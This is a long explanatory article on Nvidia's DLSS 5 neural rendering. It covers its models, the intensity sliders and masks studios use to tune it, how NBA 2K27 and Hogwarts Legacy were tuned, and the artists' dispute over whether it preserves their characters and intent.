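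An invented character has no photograph to check the picture against. In Hogwarts Legacy, players design their own student, so the closest thing to a correct face is the one they chose with DLSS 5 off. Realism is also a less certain goal there, because an artist may have made a character's skin smooth on purpose. The network learned from images of the real world, so it tends to make skin look more like real skin, which suits a basketball video game better.

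Tom's Guide calls DLSS 5 fantastic in photorealistic games and expects it to look weird in stylized ones. The examples so far come from mods, which apply the network without a studio's adjustments, and not all of them support that expectation. Notebookcheck thought a modded Witcher 3 kept its art direction well, although the hero Geralt had gained scars and wrinkles. None of the four officially supported games has cartoon-like characters, so the claim about stylized games hasn't been tested in a version tuned by a studio.

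### The launch model and the October model

Nvidia says the smaller October model gives image quality comparable to the earlier model's. TechSpot compared the two in NBA 2K27 and found little change. A smaller network could still do worse in unusual scenes. Good places to look would be hair and spectators just uncovered by a passing arm.

TechSpot also asks whether Nvidia has toned down the effect. It saw little difference between September and October in the one game that had both models. The effect clearly became weaker between March and the released versions, but the settings changed as well as the model. Nvidia representatives said the March demonstration had every intensity slider at maximum, according to Notebookcheck, while Visual Concepts tuned NBA 2K27 itself. The PC Gamer preview also suggests that the settings matter, because its writer saw the unnatural look at higher settings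 and much less of it at the tuned ones. A change of settings could account for most of the calmer look in Hogwarts Legacy too.

Screenshots of the same replay with both models would give a more precise answer. For any patch of the picture:

relative strength = (October brightness − brightness with DLSS 5 off) ÷ (launch brightness − brightness with DLSS 5 off)

If a cheek measures 0.40 with DLSS 5 off, 0.50 with the launch model and 0.47 with the October model, the October model's relative strength is 0.07 ÷ 0.10, or 70 percent. A result near 100 percent across many patches would mean Nvidia had kept the effect as strong as it was at launch. The studio's settings have to be identical for both models, or the result could reflect a change in settings instead.

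### Why reviewers disagree

Engadget and DSOGaming used the same model of card, and both liked the close-ups but thought the on-screen players changed little during normal play. DSOGaming still says NBA 2K27 with DLSS 5 is the best-looking sports game on any platform, while Engadget concludes that the improvement doesn't justify the cost. Much of the disagreement comes from what each reviewer considers important. Someone who makes replay clips gets far more from DLSS 5 than someone who plays online from the overhead camera. PC Gamer also accepted that DLSS 5 can look good but objected to the lost frame rate.

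Expectations also affect how people judge the picture. DSOGaming noticed that the effect was weaker than in most mods, and Engadget was relieved that it didn't resemble the leaked images from other games. Viewers who have seen the March footage will probably find the effect in NBA 2K27 restrained, while those who have seen only last year's game might be more impressed.

Other disagreements are about facts, and a careful comparison can settle them. For example, anyone can check Geralt's new scars by counting those on his face with DLSS 5 on and off. If the numbers differ, the network has changed the character. Notebookcheck liked the result, but that is a matter of taste. The same comparison can show whether a shirt fold has moved or a reflection contains something that isn't there.

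Warmer skin and glossier sweat are mostly matters of taste, but other changes can be checked. Nvidia's comparison images contain both kinds. The company points to the warmth in Tyrese Haliburton's face and to crisper shadows in the folds of his arm sleeve. The folds can be checked because they should have the same shape and position in both pictures, with only the shading different.

### Blind tests and measurements

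Nobody appears to have published a blind test of DLSS 5, in which viewers judge pictures without knowing which is which. Blind tests of the older features exist. TweakTown's *Blind test shows PC gamers prefer NVIDIA DLSS 4.5 image quality* describes one in which over 1,000 gamers compared DLSS 4.5 upscaling with native rendering and with FSR, the equivalent from Nvidia's rival AMD, across six games. DLSS 4.5 won with 48.2 percent, which TweakTown calls a majority, though it is just under half. The preference is still clear, because random choice among three versions would give each about 33 percent.

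A similar test of DLSS 5 should first establish whether people can see the difference at all. Two people can try this at home with a paused replay and the frame-rate counter hidden. Before each round, one flips a coin to decide whether DLSS 5 is on or off, and sets it while the other looks away. The other then has to say which it is. Someone who is only guessing has about a 1 percent chance of getting at least nine out of ten right. Ideally, they would run ten rounds on a close-up and ten on the overhead view.

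A larger test of preference would need video as well as stills, with the same frame rate in every clip. Otherwise viewers might choose a clip for its smoother motion, or recognize DLSS 5 by its lower frame rate. Someone other than Nvidia should pick the scenes before seeing the results and include a fair proportion of ordinary play. Viewers should say separately which clip they prefer, which looks more real and which is closer to the original character. A person could reasonably choose DLSS 5 for the first two and the unaltered game for the third.

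Automatic image scores can't replace such a test. A common one, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measures how far a picture is from a reference:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² ÷ mean squared error)

A higher peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) means that an image is closer to its reference. DLSS 5 has no full-quality original to compare against, so a tester would have to use the frame without DLSS 5, and a network that changed nothing would get the best possible score. PSNR can also mislead when the changes are small. Brightening every pixel by 10 levels gives a score of about 28 decibels, while ruining a face that covers a thousandth of the screen, with errors of 60 levels, gives a better score of about 43.

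A studio could create a better reference for at least one scene by building a film-quality version of an athlete's head, with layered skin and separate hairs, and rendering it offline under the same arena lamps. It could then compare the game's pictures with DLSS 5 on and off to see whether DLSS 5 brings the ear, the hairline and the shadow under the chin closer to the offline render.

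## How a studio adds and tunes it

A studio connects its game to DLSS 5 through Nvidia's Streamline framework or a plugin for Unreal Engine 5. It then chooses one of the models Nvidia supplies, sets two intensities for the whole picture and uses masks to treat particular objects differently. Players can only turn the effect on or off, so the studio has to find one look for everybody.

### Nvidia's July presentation

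Nvidia first demonstrated these tools at SIGGRAPH in July, where Edward Liu spent 22 minutes of an hour-long keynote on DLSS 5. Timm notes in *DLSS-5-Settings* that Liu didn't respond directly to the spring's criticism, although the whole talk was clearly meant to calm it. Liu described the main challenge as "looking real" while "staying true to the original content". He said, for example, that a scar would never vanish from a character's face, though it might look more realistic. That promise doesn't rule out the network adding details.

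In March Nvidia had used well-known games. This time it used its own demo scenes: a garden with red roses, a man in traditional clothes surrounded by fruit, and a still life. *NVIDIA DLSS 5 Hands Over Full Control To Artists* (Mujtaba, 2026) shows them with the effect on and off. Viewers had no existing attachment to the characters in these scenes. But the scenes show little about how well the tools work in a full game, and Club386 complained in *Nvidia unveils DLSS 5 game developer controls, stressing it respects artistic intent* that Nvidia still hadn't shown gameplay. It also asked what had happened to the shaders for cartoon styles and glass that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had promised after the March backlash.

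In March, Nvidia promised controls for intensity, color grading and masking. By July, the controls were two intensity settings and a choice of models, and Nvidia said it was building more in response to feedback from studios.

### Connecting the game

Streamline is open-source code that connects a game to graphics features such as DLSS. A developer integrates it once and can then use several features, including upscaling from other chip companies, according to Nvidia. Nvidia's guide to Streamline was written for DLSS 4, but DLSS 5 uses the same framework, so the first three steps below should carry over:

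1. The developer routes the game's graphics commands through Streamline, with every feature still switched off, and keeps track of how the graphics chip is using each image in memory.
2. The game checks the digital signatures on Streamline's DLL before loading it, in case someone has tampered with the file.
3. The game checks whether the PC supports each feature and shows an error message if it doesn't.
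4. For DLSS 5, the game passes on the color and motion vectors of each frame.

A studio whose game already supports Super Resolution through Streamline has done most of this work. Nvidia calls the integration straightforward, and the modders' quick results with the leaked file support that.

Mistakes at this stage can look like faults in the network. If a game supplies the wrong motion vectors for a swinging arm, the network will take the arm's earlier lighting from the wrong place, which may smear the image. The studio should also draw scores and subtitles after the DLSS 5 pass, or the network will process them as part of the scene.

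Nvidia doesn't name a plugin for Unity, another popular engine, but a developer has published an unofficial one. *Open-Source DLSS 5 Neural Rendering Integration for Unity 6.3 URP* runs DLSS 5 as a post-processing effect, altering the picture after the engine has rendered it. Developers can adjust the effect through Unity's Volume system, which can apply different settings in different parts of a game's world. The developer wrote the plugin with a lot of help from AI and had tested it only on RTX 30 cards, which Nvidia doesn't support for DLSS 5, so a studio would need to test it before releasing anything with it.

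### Choosing a model

In July, Nvidia showed three models, labelled A, B and C. They do the same job, but Nvidia trained them on different data, and they turn the same frame into different pictures. Timm reproduces a slide that shows one character rendered with different models at the same intensity, so the differences between the images come from the model alone.

Liu's reason for not supplying only the best one, as Club386 reports it, is that these scenes have no ground truth, meaning no correct picture to compare the results with. Several versions of an invented character's skin can be equally plausible, so someone at the studio has to pick one.

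A studio can use one model throughout the game or switch models between scenes. Nvidia suggests one model for dense outdoor foliage and another for dramatic indoor scenes, or different models for gameplay and cutscenes. Club386 and TweakTown's *NVIDIA showcases the detailed developer controls artists will have with DLSS 5* say the choice can also vary from object to object. If two models had to process the same frame, they would take roughly 8 milliseconds instead of 4 on an RTX 5090 at 4K, based on the earlier estimate for the October version. Switching between scenes avoids the extra time because only one model runs at a time.

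The models may also differ in speed. TweakTown says so in an automatically generated answer on its site, which is weak evidence. Nvidia's launch statement mentions only different parameter weights and outputs. If they do differ in speed, the frame rate could change whenever the game switches models, even between equally demanding scenes.

### The two intensities

Structure Intensity and Tone Intensity control how much of the network's change reaches the screen. The two settings work at different scales. Image specialists call details that vary over a few pixels high-frequency and changes across a large area low-frequency.

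Structure Intensity controls fine details, including reflections, subsurface scattering, contact shadows (the narrow dark lines where two surfaces meet) and ambient occlusion (the darkening of creases and corners that little light reaches). Nvidia describes this slider as the main control for realism. Tone Intensity controls broader lighting and color, and at zero it leaves the colors as the game rendered them.

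Nvidia hasn't published the calculation, but the simplest one that fits its description is:

new brightness = original brightness + T × broad change + S × fine change

T and S are the Tone and Structure settings, which range from 0 to 1. Suppose an athlete's neck has a brightness of 0.40 everywhere. The network would brighten the skin to 0.48 and add a contact shadow with a brightness of 0.30 where the collar touches it. The broad change is +0.08, and the shadow adds a fine change of −0.18.

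| Tone | Structure | Open skin | Shadow at the collar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

In the third row, Tone Intensity is zero and the open skin keeps its original color, but the shadow still darkens the pixels it covers. So Nvidia's promise of "exact colors" at zero can apply only to an area's overall color, unless the studio also sets Structure Intensity to zero.

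Lower settings keep the output closer to the original, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA DLSS 5 Gives Developers More Control Over Neural Rendering*. They don't change the direction of the effect. If the network makes a moonlit street warmer, a lower Tone Intensity makes it less warm, but no setting of this slider makes it colder than the original. An artist who wants a colder street has to try another model or adjust the game's own lighting.

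One example in Nvidia's launch statement, a chef in a ramen restaurant, mostly involves Structure Intensity. With DLSS 5 on, ambient occlusion adds depth around the chef's headband, and light passes through the ears. Nvidia says the face's proportions stay exactly as the artists designed them. The statement doesn't give the slider values, so the example shows what kinds of change to expect but not how strong a particular setting is.

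The border between fine and broad isn't always clear. Subsurface scattering puts a thin red line along the edge of an ear, but it also warms a whole cheek, which seems closer to tone. Camera distance may matter too. The shadow under an athlete's nose covers many more pixels in a close replay than during play, so if Nvidia separates the two scales by size in pixels, the same shadow could respond to a different slider in each view. Studios would then have a good reason to tune gameplay and cutscenes separately.

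### Masks

The intensities apply to the whole frame until the studio adds masks. An automatic mask uses AI to recognize types of objects, such as characters, so nobody has to label them by hand. The studio can then strengthen the effect on the environment and reduce it on people, or do the opposite.

For an engine mask, an artist selects objects or groups of objects in the game. The engine drew them, so it can identify the pixels they cover without the mistakes an automatic mask might make, such as treating a marble statue as a person. In July, Nvidia gave bottles, grapes and a pitcher their own Structure and Tone settings, according to TechSpot. An artist could make the glass sparkle without making the grapes look wet. TweakTown reports that a studio can also switch the effect off for chosen objects.

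A mask can also hold a different strength for every pixel. In the simplest version, the computer multiplies the network's change by the mask's value:

new brightness = original brightness + mask × change

A mask needs soft edges when it divides one continuous surface. Suppose the network brightens skin by 0.08 and the studio sets the mask to 0.25 on the face and 1 on the neck. The face becomes 0.02 brighter and the neck 0.08. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, the difference is about 15 levels, and players would probably notice a line along the jaw. If the mask's value changes gradually over 30 pixels, brightness changes by only about half a level per pixel.

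Masks protect an object's look but probably don't save processing time. The network needs the object's surroundings to work out its lighting, so it most likely processes the whole frame even if a mask then discards half the result.

### What bad settings look like

Most of the faults in this table follow from what the controls do. Reporters and viewers have described only the two marked as reported.

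| Control | Bad setting | What players would see | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Different models on either side of a doorway | A character's skin changes abruptly on the way through | Definition |
| Both intensities | Maximum | The picture resembles AI-generated video | Reported by Club386 from the July demo |
| Both intensities | Very low | Hardly any difference, but still a lower frame rate | Reported by viewers of the Hogwarts Legacy trailer, though the settings aren't known |
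| Structure Intensity | Too high for faces | Deep creases and shadows that make a character look older | Definition |
| Tone Intensity | Too high | A deliberately gloomy corridor becomes bright or warm | Definition |
| Tone Intensity | Too low beside a high Structure Intensity | Detailed, shiny skin under flat lighting | Definition |
| Automatic mask | Recognizes a person in some frames only | The face flickers between two looks | Definition |
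| Engine mask | Leaves out one object | One bottle gleams differently from the rest of the set | Definition |
| Per-pixel mask | Hard edge | A line across skin or cloth | Definition |

The maximum setting is the best documented of these because Nvidia's March demonstration also used it. A fault in a scene can have more than one possible cause. An aged face, for instance, could come from the wrong model, too much Structure Intensity or a missing mask. An artist can find the cause by pausing the scene and changing one setting at a time.

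### How Visual Concepts tuned NBA 2K27

Visual Concepts wants NBA 2K27 to look as much as possible like a television broadcast, so its artists can use footage of real games as a reference.

Peter Kavic, a senior producer at the studio, describes the tuning in Nvidia's launch statement. As described above, the team first set the overall tone and style, matching them to the game's existing art direction. It then used a "per pixel uplift control mask" to adjust the detail on characters, because it wanted to treat the athletes' likenesses with great care.

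The DLSS 5 pass doesn't change the meshes scanned from the athletes' faces, but shading affects the shape people see, as it does with makeup. A darker shadow beside the nose can make it look narrower or more prominent. With a mask, the studio can limit that shadow and keep the glow in the ears.

Suppose the network darkens the crease beside an athlete's mouth from 0.40 to 0.28, making the athlete look several years older. With a mask value of 0.25 there, the crease darkens only to 0.37. The ears and hairline can keep a mask value of 1. These numbers are invented, and Kavic doesn't give the studio's actual values or say which model it chose.

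Nvidia's comparison images show changes to Cade Cunningham's skin and hair and to Jayson Tatum's facial hair and jersey, so Visual Concepts didn't use the mask to exclude the athletes altogether. Kavic says DLSS 5 brought "a real jump to photorealism across the game". The studio had reasons to be enthusiastic as Nvidia's launch partner, but the account of its workflow is specific enough to be useful.

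### Hogwarts Legacy

Nvidia said the aim in Hogwarts Legacy was to "boost environmental uplift while preserving character identity", according to Creative Bloq. It uses almost the same phrase in its launch statement to explain what automatic masks are for. Avalanche Software therefore probably applied a stronger effect to the castle and grounds than to the people, either with a mask or with low settings for characters.

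One cautious setting for all characters would be more practical for a game in which players design their own student. Visual Concepts works with a known list of athletes and can check each one, but a character creator with 20 face shapes, 20 hairstyles and 10 skin tones (invented figures) would allow 4,000 combinations, too many for artists to inspect by hand.

Players may barely notice an effect tuned this cautiously. One viewer of the launch trailer joked that the comparison was "Before vs Before", and another complained that the game now lost frames per second for almost nothing. The complaint about speed is reasonable, because the pass takes about as long at a low intensity as at a high one. A studio that turns the effect far down should consider whether it is still worth offering.

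### Testing and updates

Peddie expects studios to test the network's output as carefully as they test shaders, textures and lighting. That is a large job, because three models and two sliders with 11 positions each (0 to 100 percent in steps of 10) give a single scene 363 combinations before anyone adds a mask. A studio can reduce the work by first comparing the three models at the same intensity, as Nvidia did on its slide, and then adjusting the sliders only for the model it chooses.

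A new model can undo some of this tuning. Liu said in July that better training data and methods would improve the picture without slowing the network, but the same slider position might then produce a stronger glow or a darker crease. HardverFokusz.hu's *Nvidia DLSS 5* (2026) reports that developers have to approve the AI model manually for each game, which would give them a chance to check for such changes. The October update is consistent with this, since Nvidia gave NBA 2K27 its own date for switching to the faster model.

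DLSS 5's deterministic design makes it easier to compare an old model with a new one. A studio can record the frames and motion vectors of a difficult scene and run them through both models with the same settings. A program can then mark every pixel that differs by more than a chosen amount, so artists need to look only at the marked areas, such as a face that has become darker around the eyes.

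## Does it preserve the artists' work?

Nvidia says DLSS 5 leaves artists in control of how their games look. Many artists and developers who saw the first demonstration in March 2026 thought it painted over their work. The effect is more restrained in the released games, but the dispute continues. Nvidia points out that DLSS 5 doesn't change geometry, that studios can adjust it and that players can turn it off, but none of this fully answers the artists' complaints.

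### The March demonstration

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, presented DLSS 5 on March 16 at GTC, the company's conference. PC Gamer's *'Bad ending'* (2026) reports that the presentation took just over one minute of a two-hour keynote and included little about how the model works or how far a studio can adjust it. The clips came from Capcom's horror game Resident Evil Requiem, Bethesda's space game Starfield, Hogwarts Legacy and EA Sports FC. The PC had two RTX 5090 cards, one only to run the network, and Thacker put the price of the pair at about $7,000.

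Some reporters tried DLSS 5 themselves. Shrout (2026), an analyst who once led technical marketing at Intel, switched it on and off in several games and found significant improvements across the whole picture. According to the headline of Palumbo (2026), Digital Foundry's founder hadn't seen such an astonishing demo for quite some time. Most people saw only the published clips and screenshots, and much of their criticism concerned one face.

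That face belongs to Grace Ashcroft, a lead character in Resident Evil Requiem. Mike York, an animator on Red Dead Redemption 2, criticized it in a video covered by Windows Central's *Veteran game dev reacts to NVIDIA's infamous AI-powered DLSS 5*. JP Kellams, another experienced developer, defended it in posts quoted in PC Gamer's *Cripple their sales, tank their stock price* (2026). The last column of this table covers whether a change in shading could explain what they saw.

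| Feature | What they noticed | Could shading alone explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes | York: they no longer point the same way | Partly. A shifted highlight can seem to turn an eye, but a shifted iris is a change of content |
| Lips | York: wrinkles that weren't there before. Kellams: creases, as on real lips | Only if the game's own model already has the creases |
| Ear and nose | York: different shapes | Possibly, through deeper shadows |
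| Ear stud | Kellams: it catches the light properly | Yes |
| Skin | Kellams: better subsurface scattering | Yes |

York and Kellams agree that Grace's lips gained lines. York counts them as damage, while Kellams thinks they improve a character whose skin was too perfect.

TechRepublic's *Nvidia DLSS 5 Backlash* reports that players objected to exaggerated sharpness and bright highlights in Starfield that made characters look oddly stage-lit, and that people compared Grace's appearance to an Instagram beauty filter. Engadget's *Gamers are right to be disgusted by NVIDIA's DLSS 5* compares the effect to the filters that make people more presentable on Zoom. Steve Karolewics, a rendering engineer at the studio Respawn, called it "an overbearing contrast, sharpness, and airbrush filter", as quoted in VGC's *Resident Evil Requiem producer says DLSS 5 anger*.

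The comparison to a beauty filter is natural because a filter also starts with a finished picture, recognizes a face in it and redraws parts of that face. People expect changes such as fuller lips and more flattering light. Shrout objects that the label doesn't cover what DLSS 5 does to the rest of the frame, such as giving shape to a coffee maker in Starfield that had looked flat. Nvidia's staff told him that faces stand out because players have already seen realistic environments in games but not realistic people. This may explain why viewers noticed the faces first, but it doesn't show that the faces were right.

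### Do the characters still look like themselves?

The day after the announcement, Thurrott's *Nvidia Says its New DLSS 5 Tech is the “GPT Moment”* said that characters in Resident Evil Requiem and Starfield looked pretty much like different people. York said of Grace, "It's a different girl".

Huang told reporters that the critics were "completely wrong". He said developers keep control of the geometry and textures, and he described DLSS 5 as "generative control at the geometry level" rather than post-processing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says gamers are 'completely wrong' about DLSS 5* (2026). He was friendlier on Lex Fridman's podcast soon afterward, saying he understood the gamers' view, but he maintained that DLSS 5 is true to the geometry in every frame and that "it enhances, but it doesn't change anything". PC Gamer's *'I don't love AI slop myself' says Nvidia chief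 Jensen Huang* found the distinction between enhancing and changing debatable.

The network never receives the game's meshes, so the phrase "at the geometry level" is hard to justify. Huang is right that the geometry stays the same, but retouching a screenshot in Photoshop also leaves the game's geometry unchanged.

Players recognize a character from the pixels on the screen, so a small change there can matter a great deal. An eyeball is about 24 millimeters across, so moving the iris 1 millimeter sideways looks like turning the eye by about 5 degrees. If Grace's head is 1,000 pixels tall on the screen, that millimeter is only about 4 pixels. To someone standing a meter away, she would seem to look about 8 centimeters to one side, roughly at their ear instead of between their eyes, even though the eyeball's mesh hadn't moved. Similarly, the border between lip and skin is partly a change of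 color in a texture, so if the network spreads the red a little further, the lips look fuller on the same mesh.

None of this proves that Grace lost her identity, because people look different under a bathroom lamp and at sunset, and their friends still recognize them. A fair test would show players frames of Grace from many scenes, some with DLSS 5 on, mixed with frames of similar women. If players recognized her less often with DLSS 5 on, the network would have weakened the likeness. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

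Capcom producer Kumazawa later told Eurogamer that the anger meant Capcom had got Grace's design right, according to TechRadar's *Resident Evil Requiem producer says the negative reaction*. The comment suggests that players were attached to the original face, but it isn't a defense of the altered one.

Changing a face matters more when it belongs to a real person. Sam Barlow, who made the game Her Story, asked in March how a game starring Léa Seydoux and Elle Fanning could legally change their faces. He noticed that Nvidia had picked only games without actors' likenesses, although one of them, EA Sports FC, features real footballers.

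Six months later, Nvidia launched DLSS 5 in a game full of real athletes, and Visual Concepts used a mask to protect their likenesses. The mask is some of the better evidence in the dispute, because the studio wouldn't have needed it if unchanged geometry were enough to preserve a face.

### Would games start to look the same?

Illustrator Corey Brickley imagined blending every famous woman into one and then seeing only her. Jon Ingold, co-founder of the studio Inkle, posted a picture of its game Heaven's Vault and argued that DLSS 5 would remove the main character. PC Gamer took this as a warning about characters who don't fit certain beauty norms. Andi Santagata, who used to work on big-budget games, told Kotaku for *We Spoke To Game Devs And All Of Them Hate DLSS 5* that the network makes averaged guesses about how things should look, and that this removes the personality from the developers'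 choices.

A simple formula shows what would follow if Santagata is right:

new value = original value + k × (typical value − original value)

The typical value is the one the network learned in training, and k is how strongly the network pulls toward it, from 0 to 1. Suppose one character has matte skin, with a shininess of 0.2, and another has oily skin, at 0.6. If the typical value is 0.5 and k is 0.5, they end up at 0.35 and 0.55, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2. With k at 0.1, the gap is still 0.36. A studio that turns the effect down therefore keeps more of the difference, but in this model no setting can widen the original gap.

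The real network is more complicated than the formula. It recognizes materials, so it may push wet skin toward one look and dry skin toward another, in which case characters would look more alike only within each group. Its training may also let it keep unusual features instead of averaging them away. The formula describes a risk and doesn't measure how DLSS 5 behaves.

Huang answered that developers can fine-tune the result to match their own style, and might try a cartoon shader or a world made of glass. He also conceded on the podcast that AI-generated content "increasingly looks similar". He suggested that studios could train their own models and, in the future, direct DLSS 5 with a prompt or an example picture. Nvidia's September description of the tools includes neither option.

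In March, Shrout reported that a single model served every game, and offered this as evidence that DLSS 5 was more than a face filter. But using one model also strengthens the worry that games will look alike, because the same learned patterns would shape them all. Nvidia's later decision to supply several models was therefore a real concession. Models with different learned patterns could keep two games visually distinct, although characters within each game might still grow more alike.

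Art director Bryan Heemskerk feared that games would all look hyper-realistic, and that artists might become lazy if they knew DLSS 5 would fix things. He also said that FromSoftware doesn't love the artistic direction of the Demon's Souls remake, according to Push Square's *PS5 Game Devs Collectively Clown on Nvidia's Controversial DLSS 5 Tech* (2026). Such remakes show that people can also move a game away from its original style, but they do it one game at a time, and a team can discuss each decision.

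The version leaked in August gave critics new examples. Creative Bloq's *The Nvidia DLSS 5 controversy continues* compared the altered Cloud, the hero of Final Fantasy VII, to Scarlett Johansson in a wig. It also reported that young characters looked haggard, so the network doesn't always make people more glamorous. But no studio had tuned those pictures, and no officially supported game has a cartoon-like style that would test the worry.

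### Who decides the light and the mood?

Karla Ortiz, an artist who has worked for Ubisoft and Blizzard, objected that DLSS 5 changes focal points and lighting as well as faces. She wrote that developers would have chosen hyper-realism if they had wanted it. Alwei, a game developer in Japan, said that artists put a firm intention into their work and that it loses its meaning if they can't control the result.

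Nvidia argues that the rendered frame was never quite what the artists wanted, because they had to simplify it to keep the game fast. Todd Howard, the head of Bethesda Game Studios, made the same argument in Nvidia's announcement, saying that the artistic style could now shine through. Charlie Guillemot, co-chief executive of Ubisoft's Vantage Studios, said that DLSS 5 was helping the team build the worlds it had always wanted in Assassin's Creed Shadows.

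Both sides can point to real examples. A face may look flat because the game had no time to compute light under the skin, or because an artist wanted it flat. The pixels are the same in both cases, so the network can't distinguish technical compromises from artistic decisions unless someone at the studio indicates them through the settings.

Shrout's coffee maker faded into the background with DLSS 5 off and stood out as a solid object with it on, which he considers an improvement. But artists often keep background objects dull so that players look somewhere else. Suppose an artist gives a letter on the counter a brightness of 0.6 and leaves the objects around it at 0.1. If the network raises those objects to 0.2, the letter goes from six times as bright as its surroundings to three times, which makes it easier to miss, even though each object may look more realistic.

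Jun Takeuchi, an executive producer at Capcom, endorsed DLSS 5 but came close to making Ortiz's point. He said that at Capcom every shadow, texture and ray of light "is crafted with intention". If so, a network that changes the shadows needs the approval of the people who made them.

Studios can address much of this objection with DLSS 5's controls. Nvidia told Shrout that a studio could set the effect to 100 percent on water, 30 percent on wood and 120 percent on characters in one scene, and adjust contrast, saturation and gamma (the brightness of the midtones). These color controls matter a lot for mood, but Nvidia's launch description lists Tone Intensity instead, which is less useful to an artist who wants different colors from the ones the network produces.

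Bethesda responded to the criticism on the day of the announcement. It called the footage "a very early look" and said its art teams would keep adjusting the lighting and final effect, which they would control (PC Gamer, *Bethesda weighs in on negative DLSS 5 reaction*, 2026). Bethesda was thus acknowledging that the March footage didn't yet have the look its artists wanted. Starfield still had no official support in early December, so nobody can compare the promise with a finished version.

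Kellams thinks the word "AI" spoiled people's judgment, and that they would have been thrilled by the same pictures if they had been shown as a demonstration of new hardware. That could be true of many viewers, but it doesn't answer Ortiz, whose complaint about changed focal points would apply equally to a lighting artist who rearranged a scene without asking.

### Did the artists agree to it?

Insider Gaming quoted an unnamed Ubisoft developer as saying, "We found out at the same time as the public". Developers at Capcom were reportedly shocked too, because the company had historically been "anti-AI". PC Gamer's *Capcom and Ubisoft developers surprised by DLSS 5 announcement* asked who really decides whether developers use DLSS 5.

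Ben Berraondo, who runs Nvidia's global public relations, said that Capcom had approved the altered Grace. Notebookcheck suggests that executives may have made the decision without telling the artists. Both accounts can be true, since a few people can approve a demonstration without informing the hundreds who worked on the game. Companies also keep announcements secret for ordinary business reasons. The fact that some employees were surprised therefore doesn't prove that Capcom consulted no artists.

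The opposite claim also has a weakness, because it comes from Nvidia, which sells the product. Nvidia told Shrout that technical artists at the studios were arguing for DLSS 5 internally because it brought their characters closer to what they had intended. Some probably were, but Shrout names none of them.

The public endorsements came from Howard, Takeuchi and Guillemot, who are all senior managers. Howard and Takeuchi have also made games for many years, so their opinions carry some artistic weight, but they can't speak for every character artist on their teams.

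How much the controls help artists depends on who at the studio sets them. Suppose the art director wants a Structure Intensity of 0.2 for the faces, and the marketing department wants 0.8 because a subtle change looks dull in a trailer. The software accepts either number. Huang can truthfully say that the developer has direct control in both cases, but the artists have it only if the studio uses the art director's number. Independent developer Rami Ismail made a similar point when he joked to Kotaku about a huge corporation smearing slop over years of his work while assuring him that he had full artistic control.

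Hogwarts Legacy came out in 2023, more than three years before its DLSS 5 update, so some of the people who designed its characters may have left. The current team can make careful choices on their behalf but can't always ask them. Even for NBA 2K27, the best-documented case, the account of the tuning comes from a senior producer, Kavic, who speaks of what "we" can control but doesn't say who had the final word on an athlete's face.

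Some artists are also worried about their jobs. Thacker thinks studios could ask artists for simpler models and let DLSS 5 add the detail, as some visual effects companies already do with other AI tools. PC Gamer asks what would stop executives from employing fewer artists if they thought generated assets were more profitable. Relying on DLSS 5 for detail is less practical for now, because studios still need a good-looking version for consoles and the many PCs that can't run it. The pressure on jobs would grow if most players had suitable hardware.

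### What the off switch protects

Players who dislike the result can turn it off. For that reason, the 3D artist tarava777 compared DLSS 5 to an optional "aftermarket mod", and Bethesda promised that it would be "totally optional for players". *Nvidia CEO says he's 'empathetic' to DLSS 5 concerns* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Huang described it as one more tool that developers could decline and compared it with the skin shaders Nvidia already offers them.

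The switch protects players by letting them see the picture without DLSS 5, but it does little for an artist who objects to how other people see the work. Players who leave DLSS 5 on see the altered character, and so does everyone who watches their videos. In the weeks after the announcement, the altered Grace was probably better known than the original.

Motion smoothing, which many televisions use to make films look smoother by adding frames, is a precedent. Directors have objected to it for years even though viewers can turn it off. The director of Kingdom Come: Deliverance II made the same comparison in March, but took it as a sign that DLSS 5 would spread. He called the demonstration an uncanny beginning that "haters" wouldn't stop, and said DLSS 5 goes well beyond motion smoothing.

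In practice, it matters most which setting people regard as normal. Cullen Dwyer, a design lead at the studio Doinksoft, told Kotaku that the DLSS name was itself a problem because it implied the new look would be the default. The separate menu entry in NBA 2K27 at least makes it harder for players to turn on DLSS 5 by mistake when they only want a higher frame rate.

### How opinion and Nvidia's message changed

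Huang called DLSS 5 "the GPT moment for graphics", a reference to the AI models behind ChatGPT, and Nvidia's announcement covered the artists' controls in a single paragraph. Nvidia's video drew 84 percent dislikes on YouTube, and people sent death threats to the owner of Digital Foundry over the outlet's praise for DLSS 5, according to Dark Horizons' *The DLSS 5 Backlash Is Still Swirling*.

An 84 percent dislike rate on a video doesn't measure opinion as a survey would, because viewers choose whether to vote and angry ones are more likely to. Reports of developers' opinions have a similar limit. Every developer who talked to Kotaku hated DLSS 5, while PC Gamer found a few who admired it, including a Japanese computer graphics artist impressed that it could run in real time. 80 Level's *NVIDIA Says DLSS 5 Was Designed With Developers* (2026), from a site for game artists, judged that the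 vast majority of artists and developers weren't fans. This was probably right in March, but it was based on an impression rather than a count.

By July, Nvidia's message had changed. Timm reports that Edward Liu said at SIGGRAPH that respect for the artist's intent comes before everything else in the models. The talk persuaded some reporters more than players. Tom's Guide's *DLSS 5 is fully controllable from the developer* said the feature might be better than expected, while TechRadar's *I had so much hope for DLSS in the early days* reported that hatred of DLSS 5 remained strong among gamers.

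For the release, Nvidia wrote that the game's frame "defines what must remain, and the artist directs what may change". Three weeks later, it published another post about the controls. Killian (2026), in *NVIDIA Details How DLSS 5 Developer Controls Tame AI Over-Rendering*, found little new information in that post but considered it useful for developers.

Several outlets became less critical over the same period:

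| Outlet | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Thurrott | Characters looked like different people, and some results resembled "AI slop" | The reality is more complex, and developers control where the effect applies |
| T3 | The writer was "pretty definitively unimpressed" | The explanation is far clearer and the examples are better, though some faces still look glamorized |
| Engadget | Gamers were right to be disgusted | Close-ups improve, but not by enough to justify the lost frame rate |

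Both T3 entries come from one article, *Nvidia's much-discussed DLSS 5 is out*, in which the writer looks back on the March reaction. The writer had not yet tried DLSS 5, so the article mainly shows that Nvidia had explained itself better. Engadget's change of view is more informative because its September verdict came from playing NBA 2K27. The site's main objection had moved from the artists' intentions to the cost.

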